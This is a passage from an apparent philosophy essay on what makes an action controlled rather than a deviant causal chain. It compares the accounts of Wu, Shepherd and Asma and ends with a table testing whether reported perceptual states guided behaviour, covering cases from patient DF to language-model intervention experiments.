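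The test can also miss guidance that normally takes place. Briscoe and Schwenkler observe that healthy people still grasp fairly normally without the depth cues that come from using both eyes, and infer that the motor system has overlapping sources of information. Perhaps B usually supplies the width of a block, but A can supply it when B is missing, so removing B would leave the grasp intact. The finding that pulses to the lateral occipital area do not impair immediate grasps is therefore better evidence that people can do without the ventral information than that they never use it. An experimenter could learn more by giving B a false width instead of removing it, because A would then have no missing information to replace. None of the experiments on people did this.

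### Causing a movement without controlling it

Even a perfect intervention would show only that a state causes a movement, and mental states can cause movements that the person does not control. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who intends to murder his uncle. The intention makes him so nervous that he drives too fast and accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The uncle would have lived if the nephew had not intended to murder him, but the nephew did not kill him intentionally.

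Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. They are a problem for the causal theory of action, which says that an action is an event caused by the agent's mental states. Ezio Di Nucci notes that Donald Davidson, a leading defender of the theory, gave only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, because he accepted that deviant chains would create problems for any sufficient conditions.

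An experience can cause a movement in the same deviant way. A woman wants to swat a wasp, but seeing it frightens her, her arm jerks, and her hand happens to land on the wasp. If she had not seen the wasp, her arm would not have jerked. A requirement that the movement correspond to the experience excludes the ordinary version of this case, because her arm would have jerked the same way if the wasp had looked 5 cm further left. The requirement would not exclude a case in which, by chance, the fright would then have moved her arm further left too.

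### Wu's answer: attention

Wu argues in *Experts and Deviants* that theories of action have left out attention. Someone at a table sees a cup and many other things, and could respond to each in many ways. To act, she has to link one of them to one response, for example by letting the cup's position guide her reach. Wu calls the need to make this link the Many-Many Problem, and the link itself "coupling". He counts selecting the cup to guide a response as attending to it.

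On this account, an intention can be a lasting state that makes some links more likely than others, rather than an event that sets off a movement. As evidence, Wu describes how Alfred Yarbus gave people different tasks with the same painting. They looked mostly at the figures when they had to remember the clothes, and at the faces when they had to estimate how long a man in the picture had been away. Their intention to carry out the task changed where they looked, although they did not intend each eye movement.

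Wu concludes that a person controls what she does if her intention brings it about by directing appropriate coupling through attention. The nephew does not meet this condition, because his uncle's position did not inform his steering. In another version, the nephew steers towards a brightly coloured fur coat that has caught his eye, and the man wearing it is his uncle. His attention guides his steering this time, but his intention did not direct that attention to the coat.

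Davidson's climber is harder for Wu to explain because the climber has no visible target. He intends to let go of the rope that holds another man, and the intention unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. Wu thinks that to let go intentionally, the climber would have to attend unconsciously to the state of his own hand. Since many people will find this controversial, as Wu realises, he falls back on a weaker claim. He says that an intentional release would involve the intention influencing some selection of the hand, whether or not one calls that attention, and that this is missing when the climber loosens his grip.

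This fallback also helps Wu respond to Buehler's *Seeing Circles*. Wu claims that cognitive science is committed to the principle that if a person perceptually selects something to guide a task, she attends to it. Buehler argues that cognitive science has no such commitment. Even if Buehler is right, Wu can still say that the person perceptually selects something to guide the task, without calling that selection attention.

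The word "appropriate" is a more serious problem. Suppose the nephew's intention to kill his uncle makes him so anxious that he cannot take his eyes off the uncle and accidentally steers into him. The intention has directed his attention to the uncle, and his attention has guided the car, but he has not killed his uncle intentionally. Wu would have to say that this coupling was inappropriate, but his account was supposed to explain the distinction between appropriate and inappropriate coupling.

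Wu's account does help to separate whether DF controls her action from whether the state guiding it is conscious. Wu defines control relative to particular features of an action. A feature is controlled if the person intended it and her intention brought it about appropriately, and otherwise it is automatic. The exact grip and turn of the hand in an ordinary reach are therefore automatic, according to the blog post *On Automaticity and Control*. Likewise, DF controls the posting of the card, but perhaps not the precise angle of her wrist. Since Wu allows that attention can be unconscious, DF's control over the posting does not show whether the state that sets the angle is conscious.

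### Shepherd's answer: repeatable success

Shepherd's *The Contours of Control* begins with Frankie, an inept batter who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, and his intention caused the swing, but he could not do it again if the ball came in slightly higher or faster. Shepherd therefore measures a person's control by how often she would succeed if circumstances varied while her intention stayed the same.

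The result depends on how closely the behaviour has to match the intention. Across 100 different situations, Bill tries to hit the bullseye with a dart. He hits it 11 times, gets within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His success rate is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on which of these counts as success.

Shepherd uses this measure to define non-deviant causation. An intention causes behaviour non-deviantly if

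- the behaviour comes as close to what the person intended as it normally does across a large and well-selected set of situations, and
- the causes that produce it are those that normally produce her successes in those situations.

He takes an example from Alfred Mele, in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him, and his shaking hand knocks the glass over. This is deviant because a shaking hand would usually miss. DF's posting meets both conditions. She succeeds at almost any angle the experimenter chooses, and presumably in the same way each time. She has less control with the T-shaped object, which she often turned the wrong way.

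Asma (2023), in *From causation to conscious control*, objects that Shepherd has not distinguished control from mere causation. Suppose the philosopher's nerves make his hand shake whenever he intends to knock over a glass, and the shaking hand always hits the glass. His success rate is high, and shaking is how he normally succeeds, but he still has no control over his hand.

Shepherd could reply that this success would disappear in a wider range of situations, such as when someone moved the glass. He would then have to say which situations count. He requires the set to be large and to hold the person's abilities fixed in a principled way, but he also says that a set is well selected if it gives an interesting measure of her control. We seem to need to know what control is before we can apply that condition.

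A low success rate can also mislead. Asma mentions that only about 3.4% of batted balls in baseball become home runs, so even experts seldom hit one. Shepherd has a reasonable answer, because he treats control as a matter of degree, and a home run is within the normal range for an expert but not for Frankie.

Asma prefers an approach based on Elizabeth Anscombe's work, in which an agent has practical knowledge of what she is doing and how each step serves her aim. Frankie does not know how to hit a home run, so his success is an accident. The climber knows how to let go of a rope, but this knowledge does not cause his hand to loosen. Asma suggests that consciousness matters partly because it joins the parts of an action into a whole that makes sense, and that experiments may often overlook this.

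DF seems to have such knowledge, since she knows that she is posting a card and turning her hand to fit it through the slot, though she does not know the angle. Someone who accepts Asma's view can therefore hold both that DF acts consciously and intentionally and that an unconscious visual state supplies the angle. The same is true if her grip meets Phillips's condition that a state be available for guiding intentional action. These accounts of control help to decide whether an action is the person's own, but the tests of content and intervention are still needed to decide whether the state she reports had anything to do with it.

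### The tests applied to the cases

In the table below, a match means the reported content agrees with the content that guided or influenced the behaviour. Only the language-model experiments changed a reportable state in isolation.

| Case | What guided or influenced the behaviour | What was reported | Test met by the reported state | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF posts a card or grasps a block | Visual information about the slot's angle, or the block's width or edges | Angles and widths unrelated to the real ones | No match | Whether she experiences the angle or width while acting |
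| DF names a shape she is about to grasp | Visual information used to prepare the grasp | Usually the correct shape | Partial match: her answers were more accurate than her grip | Whether the shape looked different to her |
| Ebbinghaus discs, study in four laboratories | Size of the disc, including the error from the illusion | Apparent size of the disc | Match, after correction for slope | Whether the error reached the hand through experience or from a shared cause |
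| Ponzo illusion with objects of different sizes | Information closer to the true sizes | The larger object looks smaller | No match | Whether an object can look two sizes at once |
| Target moves during a saccade | The target's new position | No movement of the target | None applies, because the report concerns a different property | Whether the correction began before people saw the target in its new place |
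| Marcel's blindsight patients grasp objects | Position, size, shape and orientation | No ordinary sight of things in the blind field | No match shown | Whether the patients had faint or unreportable experiences of these properties |
| Hidden arrows affect pointing | The visible arrow, with some influence from the hidden one | The visible arrow only | Match for the visible arrow, none for the hidden one | Whether the hidden arrow's influence counts as the person's own guidance |
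| Typists slow down after hidden errors | A signal that something went wrong | Often, that the word was typed correctly | No match | Whether they felt the slip but trusted the screen |
| P.S. chooses a shovel with his left hand | The snow scene | A claw, and a chicken shed that needed cleaning | No match | Whether his right hemisphere saw the snow consciously |
| People explain a choice of face after a swap | Something about the face they first chose | Sometimes a feature that only the other face had | No match in those cases | What made them choose the first face |
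| A language model continues a Spanish passage | Information about the language outside the directions that researchers swapped | "French", after the swap | Fails the intervention test | Whether the researchers' method missed another reportable representation |
| A language model gives the number of a spider's legs | The unstated concept "spider" | Only the number, though the model could have named the animal | Often passes the intervention test: 70% of swaps on such questions changed the answer accordingly | Whether the model experiences anything |
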